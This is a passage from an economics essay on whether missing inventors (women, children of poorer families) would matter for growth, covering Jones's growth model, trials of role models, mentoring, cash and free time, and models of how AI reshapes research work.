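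Einiö and colleagues also found that people tend to invent for customers like themselves. Startups founded by women, for example, sell more to women. In their model, equal exposure almost eliminates an 18.7% gap in the cost of living between men and women, because it leads to far more products that suit women's tastes. If they are right, the missing inventors would have made some things that nobody else would have made.

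The rise to 3.44% is permanent because the model assumes, as Paul Romer's 1990 growth model did, that each inventor adds a fixed *percentage* to the stock of products, however large the stock already is. More inventors therefore mean faster growth. In a footnote, Einiö and colleagues concede that growth would eventually return to its old rate in the kind of model associated with Charles Jones.

### Jones's model and the one-time gain

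Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Hsieh's co-authors, sets out his model in full in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022). It starts from Romer's observation that a million workers need a million computers, but a spreadsheet program has to be written only once for all of them to use it. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. Since people find ideas, it ultimately depends on total research effort.

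Call the stock of ideas *A* and research effort *R*. Then

growth rate of ideas = *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Romer in effect assumed that β is zero, but the evidence is against that. American research effort has grown enormously since the 1930s, but productivity growth has been flat or falling. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s.

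In the long run the growth rate becomes constant, which requires *R*^λ and *A*^β to grow at the same rate. The stock of ideas, *A*, is then proportional to *R*^(λ/β), where *R* is research effort. Income per person is proportional to *A*^σ, where σ measures how much ideas matter to production, so it is also proportional to *R*^γ, where γ = λσ/β. Jones uses γ = 1/3 as a benchmark, which implies that doubling research effort raises long-run income per person by about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26).

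The gain comes only once because of β. Just after research effort doubles, new ideas arrive twice as fast. But researchers then use up the easy ideas sooner, and growth falls back towards its old rate. To keep growth high, the world would have to keep doubling its research effort on top of the increase it had already planned.

The table shows this with λ and σ equal to 1 and β equal to 3, which is roughly what Jones reports for the American economy. Before the doubling, research effort grows at 3% a year, about the worldwide rate in recent decades, and this produces 1% growth.

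| Years after effort doubles | Growth per year | Income compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | same |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% higher |
| 30 | 1.3% | 17% higher |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% higher |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25% higher |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 26% higher |

Half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years. In fields where ideas get harder to find more slowly, such as computer chips, the extra growth could last for a century or two.

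The gain from bringing more women into invention depends heavily on β. With β at 3, putting Einiö and colleagues' 69% increase in research effort into Jones's formula raises long-run income by 19%. In Einiö and colleagues' own model, after about twelve years income is 19% higher than it would otherwise have been, and after fifty it is double. Both calculations add the same women with the same abilities. Einiö and colleagues suggest that growth would be similar in both models for a transition that could last several decades, but with β at 3, half of the extra growth would fade within about 15 years of the increase. Women would actually enter invention gradually, which would spread the gain over a longer period and make it smaller in any one year. Jones cites an estimate by the economist Jean-Félix Brouillette that removing the barriers to women inventors could add up to 0.3 percentage points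 a year to American growth over the next century, about a fifth of what Einiö and colleagues found.

Jones's formula also puts other estimates of missing talent on the same scale.

| Change | Research effort multiplied by | Long-run income |
|---|---|---|
| Women have as much exposure to invention as men | 1.69 | 19% higher |
| Research effort doubles | 2 | 26% higher |
| World research triples as poorer countries develop | 3 | 44% higher |
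| Everyone invents as often as white men from the richest fifth of families | 4 | 59% higher |
| World research grows sevenfold as poorer countries develop | 7 | 91% higher |

Ideas cross borders, so the effort that matters is worldwide. The rows about women and about rich families therefore assume that other countries change as much as the United States does. The row about rich families also assumes that the new inventors are as productive as the existing ones.

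Jones finds it easy to imagine three or even seven times as many researchers, because fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work full time in research. If half of the economic effect arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. That would help offset the slowdown Jones expects in American growth. Population growth contributed only about 0.3 points of the 2% annual growth since the 1950s, and that contribution can last as long as the population keeps growing. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a rising share of people in research and better use of talent, all of which must eventually level off. New talent would be another temporary source of growth to replace them.

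The exponent of one third is a rough value. Jones cites a study of European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 that estimates it at between 0.7 and 1.3. With those values, doubling research effort would raise income by 62% to 146%. Jones suspects that such regional studies count gains that some places make at the expense of others.

### The assumption that researchers stay scarce

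Jones discusses "finding Einsteins" and artificial intelligence separately in a chapter on why growth might not slow. More talent raises the level of income, while automating research tasks can permanently raise the growth rate, because the machines that do those tasks, unlike people, multiply as the economy grows. If automation covers a share α of research tasks, long-run growth becomes proportional to 1/(β − α) instead of 1/β. With β at 3, automating half of research tasks would make long-run growth a fifth faster. If β is smaller than α, growth accelerates without limit. Jones is wary of this result because computers and laboratory instruments have been automating research for a century and growth has not sped up.

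Jones does not combine the two sources, but they interact. The estimates of lost future output all assume that people do the research when they value a missing researcher. The Olympiad calculations count papers that nobody else would write in mathematics, where an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as Friar reported in September 2026. Einiö and colleagues treat the amount that an inventor of given ability adds as fixed. Only the finding by Hsieh and colleagues does not depend on who will do future research, because it describes the past.

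As a rough illustration, if OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday held throughout the world's research, and a day of an agent's work were worth a day of a person's, people would supply 24% of research effort. Doubling their number would raise total effort by 24% and long-run income by about 8%, rather than 26%. At 99 agent-workdays to each human workday, income would rise by 0.3%. The world would be richer with the agents than without them, but finding the missing people would make little difference to its income.

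That arithmetic treats agents as perfect substitutes for people. If agents cannot do some part of research, such as choosing the questions, more agents could make each additional person more valuable. Agents that match ordinary inventors but not the best would remove less of the gain that Einiö and colleagues estimate, because nearly two-thirds of it comes from the most able 1% of women.

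## Trials of role models, money and free time

Economists who estimate lost talent ask what would happen if the barriers were gone, but not whether anyone knows how to remove them. Altman and Simo assume that cheap expertise or free time would do much to remove them, and others would add money or contact with inventors. Researchers have tested versions of all of these, mostly before AI could supply any of them.

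An experiment that measured invention directly would have to be very large. Suppose a programme raised the share of children who become inventors, about 2 in 1,000, by the 37% that Bell and colleagues estimated for a move to a more inventive area. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need nearly 70,000 children in each of two groups and would have to wait twenty years or more for the patents. Trials therefore measure earlier outcomes, such as a choice of degree, an exam score or a business idea. Researchers can mostly only guess how often these lead to an invention.

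### An hour with a woman scientist

Patent records can't show what girls gain from the women inventors around them. *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023) tested one-hour classroom visits by women scientists, organized by the L'Oréal Foundation, the cosmetics company's charitable arm. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In the 2015–16 school year, the researchers randomly chose half of the participating classes in 98 high schools around Paris to receive a visit. The classes had 19,451 pupils in all, in either grade 10 or the science track of grade 12, the last year of school. Half of the 56 visitors were young researchers on the foundation's fellowships, and half were scientists employed by L'Oréal.

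The visits made no difference to what grade 10 pupils chose to study the next year. In grade 12 they did, for girls.

| Programme entered after grade 12 | Girls, no visit | Effect of visit (points) | Boys, no visit | Effect of visit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any STEM | 28.9% | +2.0 | 47.0% | −0.2 |
| Selective STEM | 11.0% | +3.1 | 23.2% | +0.8 |
| Male-dominated STEM (maths, physics, computing) | 16.6% | +3.4 | 37.9% | +1.3 |
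| Female-dominated STEM (earth and life sciences) | 12.3% | −1.5 | 9.1% | −1.5 |

The girls' gains in selective and male-dominated programmes are the only statistically significant effects in the table. They amount to about one girl changing her choice of programme for every two classes visited. Some of these girls would have studied biology or geology anyway, so part of the gain came from girls switching from one science to another.

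Jaravel cites this trial as evidence that visits narrow the gender gap, but the results don't establish this. Breda and colleagues say they had too few pupils to rule out equal effects on boys and girls.

Exam results didn't improve, so the visits seem to have changed what girls wanted to do rather than their ability. The gains were concentrated among girls already strong in maths, which is encouraging because most future inventors are also strong in maths.

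The researchers also looked at what made a visit work. They gave 36 visitors extra slides about pay and jobs in science. Pupils who met these visitors were more likely to agree that science pays well, but the girls were no more likely to choose science. Visitors who worked at L'Oréal had a larger effect on girls' entry into selective programmes than the young researchers did. They gave girls a better impression of jobs in science and were less likely to leave pupils dwelling on how few women do them. These comparisons are weaker than the main one, since visitors signed up for classes on a first-come, first-served basis and only 14 of them were randomly assigned their slides. The L'Oréal Foundation also helped pay for the study.

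If the finding holds, it is further evidence that information alone, which a chatbot could supply, is not enough. But contact through a screen may still have some effect. Breda and colleagues cite an experiment by Del Carpio and Guadalupe in which a virtual role model led more women to apply for a software-coding course.

The visits cost so little that even a tiny effect on invention would justify them. If one in fifty of the girls who changed course went on to invent something she otherwise would not have, about 100 one-hour visits would produce one additional inventor. No one knows the true share, because the study follows the girls only until they enter higher education. The grade 12 girls are now about 28, so a researcher could start to find out by linking them to patent and doctorate records.

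### Teachers who run maths clubs

Mentors give pupils much more time than a visitor can. *Early Mentors for Exceptional Students* (Calaway, 2024), which was not a trial, followed pupils as far as research careers. Calaway used results from the American Mathematics Competitions, a national contest, to find exceptional pupils, and records from another contest, Math League, to find the teachers who organised maths activities. The pupils' degrees and jobs came from LinkedIn profiles.

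When a middle school first got an active mentor, its number of top scorers in the national contest rose by 248%. At high schools the number rose by 110%. Teaching alone could hardly explain such large increases, and Calaway concludes that the mentors were mainly finding able pupils who were already there. Calaway estimates that about 55% of the exceptional maths pupils at a large set of public high schools without a mentor go unnoticed because there is no mentor to find them.

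To see whether mentors also affect careers, Calaway took pupils who had already excelled in middle school and compared those whose high school had a mentor with those whose high school didn't, allowing for their middle school and their rank in the contest. Those with a mentor were more likely to:

- attend a selective university, by 5.7 percentage points
- earn a PhD, by 2.2 points
- work as a scientist or professor, by 1.7 points

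Families who care about maths may choose high schools with good maths clubs, which would inflate these figures. Calaway therefore also estimated the effects using a pupil's distance from a high school with a mentor as a source of chance variation in access to mentors. These estimates were larger, including a 41 percentage point increase in selective university attendance.

 

It is hard to believe that pupils in general would gain that much. Calaway notes that the estimate is imprecise and applies to pupils whose chance of having a mentor depended on whether one happened to be nearby.

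The typical mentor in these data did not graduate from a selective college and earns little or nothing for the work. Such teachers probably contribute by noticing a pupil, entering the pupil for a contest and keeping the club going, rather than by teaching advanced mathematics. An AI system can already explain competition problems better than most teachers. Software that every pupil used might also learn to notice promising pupils, but somebody would have to act on what it found.

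### A course that half the pupils barely used

In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) tested the effect of teaching gifted pupils remotely. National Olympiad organisations in 44 countries nominated 620 pupils, most of them among the top 20 or so in their country. The economists randomly offered some of them a free 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, from Art of Problem Solving, a company that has trained most members of the American Olympiad team. The others got an equivalent e-book and a study plan. All the pupils could sit a final exam, and those who finished in the top third each won $500.

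Offering pupils the course raised their exam performance by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. About half of those offered it hardly took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged to the end. Assuming the offer helped only through active participation, Agarwal and Gaule estimate that full engagement raised performance by 0.66 standard deviations, a large gain for pupils who were already so good. Among the 39 pupils who later competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, those who had been offered the course did better on the combinatorics problems but not on the others.

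The comparison group also had good materials, so the trial measures what a course adds to a book. Access could have a larger effect on a pupil who has neither. Even so, most of the pupils gradually stopped taking part, although they were among the world's most motivated young mathematicians and had cash at stake. Their backgrounds and earlier results explained only about a tenth of the differences in engagement. Pupils gained more if they started out stronger, lived in a capital city or came from a country with a strong Olympiad tradition, so the course did not narrow the gaps between them. Agarwal and Gaule expect AI to make advanced teaching cheaper still, which would leave persistence as the main constraint. AI tutors may hold a pupil's attention better than a fixed course, but that needs its own trials.

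Recognition may help people persist. Brazil's maths Olympiad, which 18 million pupils enter each year, gives an honourable mention to the top 4%. Moreira compared classrooms where a pupil narrowly won the award with classrooms where a pupil narrowly missed it. Winners did better in their later education, and so did their classmates, whose enrolment in selective colleges rose by 10%. Awards cost almost nothing to give, but their value depends on few people getting them.

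### Help from the patent office

One trial does measure patents. Most applicants to the US patent office hire a lawyer, and those without one often fail for reasons that have little to do with their invention. In 2014 the office set up a unit of 15 senior examiners trained to help these applicants, and randomly sent it about half of the eligible applications in the examiners' fields. The examiners phoned people, explained rejections and sometimes drafted acceptable wording for them.

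*Closing the gender gap in patenting* (Pairolero, Toole and colleagues, 2022) found that the extra help raised the chance of getting a patent for both men and women, but by about 11 percentage points more for women. Among Americans applying for the first time, the gain was 17.7 points larger for women, enough to remove the gap between men and women. Women didn't have more conversations with examiners than men did, so they seem to have benefited more from each one. The version published in 2025 puts women's extra gain at over 12 points and traces most of it to amendments that examiners wrote themselves.

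Everyone in this trial had already invented something, so the additional patents were not additional inventions. The result applies to the last stage of the process, recognition, and only to the small fraction of applicants who have no lawyer. But AI should soon be useful at this stage, since current models are good at reading official letters and drafting replies.

### Three years of cash

The best evidence on money comes from a trial that OpenAI partly funded. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through a non-profit called OpenResearch, because Altman believed that AI might make some form of basic income necessary. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the results. Two charities in Texas and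 Illinois gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their households earned about $29,900 a year on average, so the larger payment was worth 40% of household income.

Recipients reported working 1.3 hours a week less, and the share in work fell by 4.1 percentage points. They spent most of the time this freed on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time they spent improving their skills. Recipients were no more likely to complete a degree, although those in their twenties may have got slightly more education.

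The results for business are more mixed. OpenResearch's *Entrepreneurship* reports that recipients were 3 percentage points more likely to have an idea for a business, and 5 points more likely by the third year. They were also more willing to take financial risks. But they did not start significantly more businesses. The data are still consistent with an increase of up to 2.5 points, and the effect was growing when the payments ended. The businesses they did start were small. One person printed T-shirts and another bought a vending machine. By the third year, Black recipients were about 9 points more likely to have started or helped to start a business, and women 5 points more likely. OpenResearch calls these subgroup results suggestive because it looked at many subgroups without correcting for that.

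The trial was too small to detect an effect on invention, because at the rate for children of poorer families, a group of 1,000 would include about one inventor. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues plan to track the participants through March 2026, more than two years after the last payment, which might reveal slower effects on education and business (*Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*).

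### Cash for people who already make things

Ireland ran a similar experiment on artists and got a very different result. From 2022, the government paid 2,000 artists and arts workers, chosen by lottery, €325 a week, taxed as earnings, according to the Basic Income Earth Network's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025). A comparison group got €650 a year for filling in surveys. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts* reports that recipients spent 11 more hours a week on their creative work than the comparison group. They also spent 3.5 fewer hours on other jobs and had made 3.9 more works in the previous six months, according to Novara Media's *Ireland's Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success*.

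These figures come from people who had an interest in the scheme's survival, and the number of works doesn't measure their quality. Still, the gap between 11 extra hours of creative work and no detectable extra hours of self-improvement is too wide for survey answers alone to explain. The sums of money were similar, but the Irish recipients already knew what they wanted to make and had the training to make it, while the American trial selected people for their low incomes.

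For the claim about AI, this suggests that resources do much more for talented people who have already had exposure and training than for those who haven't. Bell and colleagues' career model predicts much the same. Like the Irish artists, Altman's software seller was already prepared, since he knew his customers' industry before he had the tool.

### College breaks and Kickstarter

*Slack Time and Innovation* (Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of free time without money, using 165,410 projects on Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public to fund things they want to make. American colleges take their breaks at different times, so the economists could check whether more projects appeared in a region when its students were free. The number rose by up to 45%, according to Somers in *What bored college students can teach you about innovation*. The increase was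 largest among very good and very bad projects, and projects posted during breaks were more complex and had larger teams with more varied skills.

Free time could help people launch projects by giving them ideas, or by giving them time for the planning, paperwork and promotion that a launch requires. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. If they are right, AI agents that handle these tasks could have the same effect as a break.

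The economists couldn't tell who posted each project, so some of the extra projects may have come from professors or other locals. People may also have launched projects during a break that they would otherwise have launched a month later. This shift in timing would look the same as a real increase in the weekly figures, but only a real increase would mean that talent had gone unused.

### Founders who lost other options

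AI may also give people free time by taking their jobs. Research on recessions offers some idea of what able people do when jobs are scarce. In *Forced Entrepreneurs*, Isaac Hacamo and Kristoph Kleiner (2022) studied the careers of about 640,000 American workers and found that people who graduated from college when unemployment was high were more likely to start firms. Although these founders would have preferred a job, their firms were more likely to survive, innovate and attract venture capital than firms whose founders had chosen freely to start one.

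Hacamo and Kleiner's explanation is that recessions push people who would normally take well-paid jobs into founding companies. On this account, the unused talent for founding firms is in good jobs rather than behind the barriers that Bell and colleagues describe. Some of the new firms' output also replaced work their founders would have done for an employer. Recessions end, but if AI permanently lowered demand for skilled work, it might also lower the return to founding a firm.

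### What women did with the washing machine

Simo's promise that AI will give people back hours they spend on domestic work has a precedent in household electricity. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920 and about four-fifths by 1940, and appliances followed. In *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), Valerie Ramey pieced together old time diaries and estimated that women of working age did only about six hours a week less work in the home in 1965 than in 1900. In her history *More Work for Mother* (1983), Ruth Schwartz Cowan explains that the machines saved so little time because standards of cleanliness rose and housewives took over work that servants, husbands and children used to do.

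A larger fall, of about 12 hours, came between 1965 and 2005, when many more married women had jobs. In *Engines of Liberation* (2005), Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu argue that appliances explain about half of the twentieth century's rise in married women's employment. Their estimate comes from a model, and it is hard to tell whether appliances let women take jobs or women's jobs led families to buy appliances.

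Nearly all American doctors and lawyers were still white men in 1960, twenty years after most homes had electricity. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz (2002) report in *The Power of the Pill* that women then went from 10% of first-year law students in 1970 to 36% in 1980. They give much of the credit to the contraceptive pill, which let women commit to long training. Laws against discrimination came in the same years. Free time may have been necessary for this change, but for decades it was not enough because other barriers remained.

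Women have entered invention even more slowly. Those born in 1940 grew up as appliances were spreading and reached their thirties as law schools opened up to women, yet few became inventors. Even among inventors born in 1980, under a fifth were women. Josephine Cochrane, an early exception, did not need appliances to free up her time. Jaravel recounts that she was a wealthy American who invented a dishwashing machine in the late nineteenth century because her servants kept damaging the china.

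## Economic models of who gains from AI

Money, teaching and contacts can help more people get into inventive work. Whether their contributions then matter depends on what AI leaves for people to do. Economists have modelled this and reached different answers, mainly because they assume different things about what AI can't do, or can do only at great expense.

### Opening and closing tasks

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe a model in which every researcher has the same AI tools but their other skills differ. Their example of task opening is social science data analysis, where AI can help with simulated surveys and with working out causes from data, so researchers with general analytical skills can do work that used to need a specialist. Their example of task closing is theoretical physics, where AI tools may help only people who can already form good hypotheses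 and push everyone else out of the conceptual work.

When AI makes one task easier, another can become more exclusive. If data analysis becomes easy, social scientists move into coming up with ideas, and the few with the best judgement about ideas can earn a large premium. The field becomes easier to enter and more unequal. In biology, where AI is good at designing molecules, Agrawal and colleagues expect laboratory testing of the designs to become the scarce work.

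They treat research productivity as four numbers multiplied together, one each for finding questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They call a weak stage a bottleneck, but it is a mild one, because a tenfold improvement in design alone still makes research ten times as productive. They note that Jones's recent work also puts more emphasis on bottlenecks. Jones's bottlenecks are stronger, since even unlimited automation of all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, raises output by only 50%. Similarly, a traveller who could do a third of every journey instantly could make only 50% more journeys in the same time.

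They mainly assume that human judgement will remain indispensable for roughly the next ten years. By judgement they mean a broad set of abilities, including sensitivity to context, weighing conflicting aims, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. They accept that AI may eventually acquire these. But for those ten years, they mostly assume their conclusion that AI augments scientists. In the April 2026 slides *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) says judgement is indispensable "at least for now".

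Demis Hassabis has proposed testing the assumption that AI models only interpolate between things people already know by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Mathematics may already be a counterexample. In March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that mathematicians must supply the high-level intuition because AI models only interpolate. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem six months later.

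A second model in the same paper divides scientists into those who know how to use AI and those who don't. Better AI raises the pay of the first group relative to the second. When more scientists have the skill, the gap is smaller and total output is higher. In this model, training people to use AI would widen the group who gain.

### Automating the expert part or the routine part

The history of office work shows both widening and narrowing on a larger scale. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that forty years ago both seemed likely to lose out to computers.

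| Occupation | What software took over | Change in wages | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock and calculating prices | −13% | +175% |

Software took over the easy part of accounting clerks' work and left them with reconciling accounts and solving problems, which fewer people can do. Inventory clerks lost the hard part of their work to software and were left with counting and stocking shelves, which many people can do. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring expertise by how specialised the words in a job's task descriptions were. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall.

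The same task can be expert work for one person and routine for another. Writing code is routine for a senior engineer, but Altman's "idea guy" could not do it. An AI that codes therefore lets the idea guy build software, while the engineer's remaining work becomes harder and fewer people can do it. If AI can also generate the ideas, research may become more like inventory work, with more people doing it for lower pay.

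Goldfarb, Gans and Agrawal (2024), in *Automation versus augmentation*, are optimistic that AI automation can widen the set of people whose contributions matter. London taxi drivers used to study the city's streets for three or four years, and now anyone with a phone can find the way. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but millions of other people gained a way to earn money.

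The comparison with taxi rides is weaker for inventions, because a million passengers need many drivers but a theorem needs proving only once. Task opening therefore adds contributions that matter only where there are many different things to invent. This condition plausibly holds for products aimed at small groups of users, such as the software Altman's acquaintance sold to 50 customers. It also fits the finding by Einiö and colleagues that people tend to invent for customers like themselves. It is much less likely to hold for famous open problems.

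Autor and Thompson assume in this framework that some part of each job still needs a person. If AI took over the expert tasks in an occupation and both pay and employment then fell, that would count against the framework. They treat that outcome as a separate scenario, in which machines eliminate the economic value of human expertise.

### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, show that who gains can depend on whether AI may act by itself. In their model, each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1 and can solve any problem whose difficulty is below it. Less knowledgeable people attempt problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Helping takes time, so a solver can support more workers if those workers need less help.

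AI agents join this economy with a fixed level of knowledge. *Non-autonomous* agents can only give advice, while *autonomous* agents can also attempt problems. In the model's numerical example, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and answering a question takes half as long as attempting a problem. This table shows the pay the model predicts with those numbers, where solving one problem is worth 1.

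| Person's knowledge | No AI | Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.425 | Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.85 | Advice-only AI, knowledge 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 1.31 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

Weak autonomous AI helps roughly the most knowledgeable 39% of people and hurts everyone else. It competes with less knowledgeable workers, and the best problem solvers stop working with them and supervise AI agents instead. Strong autonomous AI helps only the top 5% and roughly the bottom 63%, who can now get good advice cheaply, and it hurts the people in between.

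The least knowledgeable people benefit most from AI that can only give advice. Using an autonomous agent as an adviser takes it away from problems it could solve by itself. An agent that can only advise has no other use, so its advice is free. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a government that limited AI's autonomy would give up some output for more equality.

The people at the bottom of the table gain pay, but that doesn't mean their contributions matter in the sense used here. When someone with knowledge 0.5 solves a problem with the help of AI at 0.85, the AI could have solved it alone. Only people above 0.85 can solve problems the AI can't. There are few of them, but with AI each can solve many more of these problems. The most knowledgeable person, working alone, would solve 0.15 such problems in the time it takes to attempt one problem. By supervising 13 agents and taking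 only the problems they can't solve, the same person solves two.

So a small group at the top becomes more important as AI improves. Ide and Talamàs note that even the best people lose once AI is as knowledgeable as they are. Their model assumes that computing power is abundant and that AI has a single level of knowledge, so it never fails at an easy problem after solving a hard one. Real systems often fail this way, so people below AI's average level have more to contribute than the model implies.

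Ide and Talamàs argue that their model reconciles studies finding that AI assistants help weaker workers most with studies finding that AI replaces low-skilled workers and complements skilled ones. They also cite research on investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over work the two groups used to share. Evidence that advice-only tools help experts more than beginners, or that autonomous agents help middling workers while hurting the best, would count against the model.

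### The cost of replacing a person

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, including judgement, if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. In the model, nobody then pays more for a person's work than it would cost to get the same work from a computer. If the computing needed to match an hour of a mathematician's work costs $40, the mathematician earns at most $40 for that hour.

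Restrepo distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Computers eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo expects most human work to escape automation for this reason. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include hospitality, literature and possibly academic economics. But Restrepo lists advancing science as bottleneck work, so AI would take over the kind of work that suits people with unused inventive talent.

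In Restrepo's model, workers as a group still earn at least as much as before AI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and go on producing as they used to. But their share of income falls towards zero, since output grows with computing power and their pay doesn't. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in this future "we would not be missed". This comes close to saying that hardly anyone's contribution would matter.

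When Restrepo adds science to the model, the work of human researchers and computers adds up to a total that determines how much the world knows, as in Jones's growth model. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Ten million researchers would therefore perform at least 10^23, a hundred times as much as all the computers. But AI need not imitate a brain to replace a researcher. OpenAI's research agents already work 3.1 days for every human workday, using a small part of the world's computers, so replacing a day of research may take far less computing power than the brain estimates imply.

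Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the computing power they need and find that wages first rise and then fall as automation moves up the ranking. In Restrepo's model, people who do the last task AI can't do may earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as someone finds an algorithm that can do the task. High pay for scientific judgement today is therefore weak evidence that judgement will stay scarce.

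*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion. It argues that checking AI's work is the real limit on growth, and that people will still matter because they decide what to aim for, verify results and take responsibility for them. The disagreement is about whether computers can also do the checking. In mathematics they often can, because software can check a formal proof line by line, but a new drug still needs years of trials in patients. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) raises a related objection, that physical work may need so much more computing power than mathematics that people will keep doing essential parts of it for a long time. Both objections suggest that people will matter longer in laboratory and clinical research than in theoretical work.

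Restrepo's main assumption is that enough computing power can replace any kind of work. This assumption would look wrong if AI remained unable to do some part of research for many years while laboratories used ever more computing power on it.

### Doubling the number of researchers

How much the world gains from finding unused talent depends on how human and AI effort combine. Suppose AI supplies nine times as much research effort as people do, and a successful search for talent doubles human effort. Human effort *H* then rises from 1 to 2 while AI effort *A* stays at 9.

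| How the two combine | Formula | Total effort if people double | Long-run income | Total effort if AI grows tenfold instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | *H* + *A* | +10% | +3% | 9.1 times as much |
| Equal weights (Cobb–Douglas) | √(*H* × *A*) | +41% | +12% | 3.2 times as much |
| Each useless without the other | the smaller of *H* and *A* | +100% | +26% | no change |

The income column uses the one-third power from Jones's model. With perfect substitutes, total effort rises from 10 to 11, so income is multiplied by 1.1 to the power of one third, or about 1.03.

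The differences between the rows get larger as AI supplies more of the effort. If AI supplies 90 times as much effort as people, doubling the people adds only about 1% to total effort in the first row, but 41% in the second and 100% in the third. A search for talent that is worthwhile now could therefore become almost worthless or stay just as valuable, depending on which row is most accurate.

Restrepo's model of science fits the first row. Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgement stays human, which is closer to the third row, but their formula multiplies the stages of research, which is closer to the second. The last column suggests a way to tell the rows apart. Suppose a field uses ten times as much AI with the same number of researchers. People are the scarce ingredient if its results barely increase, but not if they grow almost tenfold. Different fields could be in different rows,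 and a field could move up the table as AI learns to do more of the work.

Even in the third row, newcomers help only if they can do the part AI can't. If that part is judgement, giving software to twice as many people doesn't double *H*. Teaching and experience might double it, but they take years.

### Research teams that grow and then shrink

*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory as a leader, who supplies judgement, and members, who carry out the experiments, code and proofs. AI makes the members' work cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it, but AI also does a larger share of that work. The number of members rises while cheaper work adds more jobs than automation removes, and then falls.

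In Fourie's benchmark, a task done by AI costs a tenth as much as one done by a person, and execution has a weight of 0.6 in producing results, while the leader's judgement has a weight of 0.4. If a laboratory starts with ten members and AI could eventually do all of their work, it changes as follows.

| Share of members' tasks done by AI | Work carried out, compared with the start | Members |
|---|---|---|
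| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 22 |
| 75% | 17 times | 42 |
| 93% | 93 times | 65 |
| 99% | 255 times | 25 |
| 100% | 316 times | 0 |

Employment keeps growing until AI does about 93% of the tasks, so growing teams are weak evidence that people will still be needed later. Most of the decline comes in the last few percentage points of automation. If more than 7.4% of the tasks always need a person, employment never falls. A laboratory where 20% of the work must stay human would grow to 48 members and stay that size.

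Fourie expects the first declines in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science, where little of the work is physical. The median forecast for the peak is early 2027 if researchers adopt AI at once, and mid-2028 with a realistic delay. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100% of the tasks that AI could do, a peak has only about an even chance of happening. AI had no detectable effect on team sizes up to the end of 2025. Fourie says the model predicts this for a period when few researchers used AI agents, so the result doesn't yet count as support for the model.

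The forecast is unusually easy to test. If AI passes the threshold in those two fields and their teams haven't peaked by the end of 2029, something in the model or its underlying measurements is wrong. The model also predicts that teams in organic chemistry, where nearly all the work is physical, won't be the first to shrink, and that teams that have shrunk because of AI won't grow again as it improves further.

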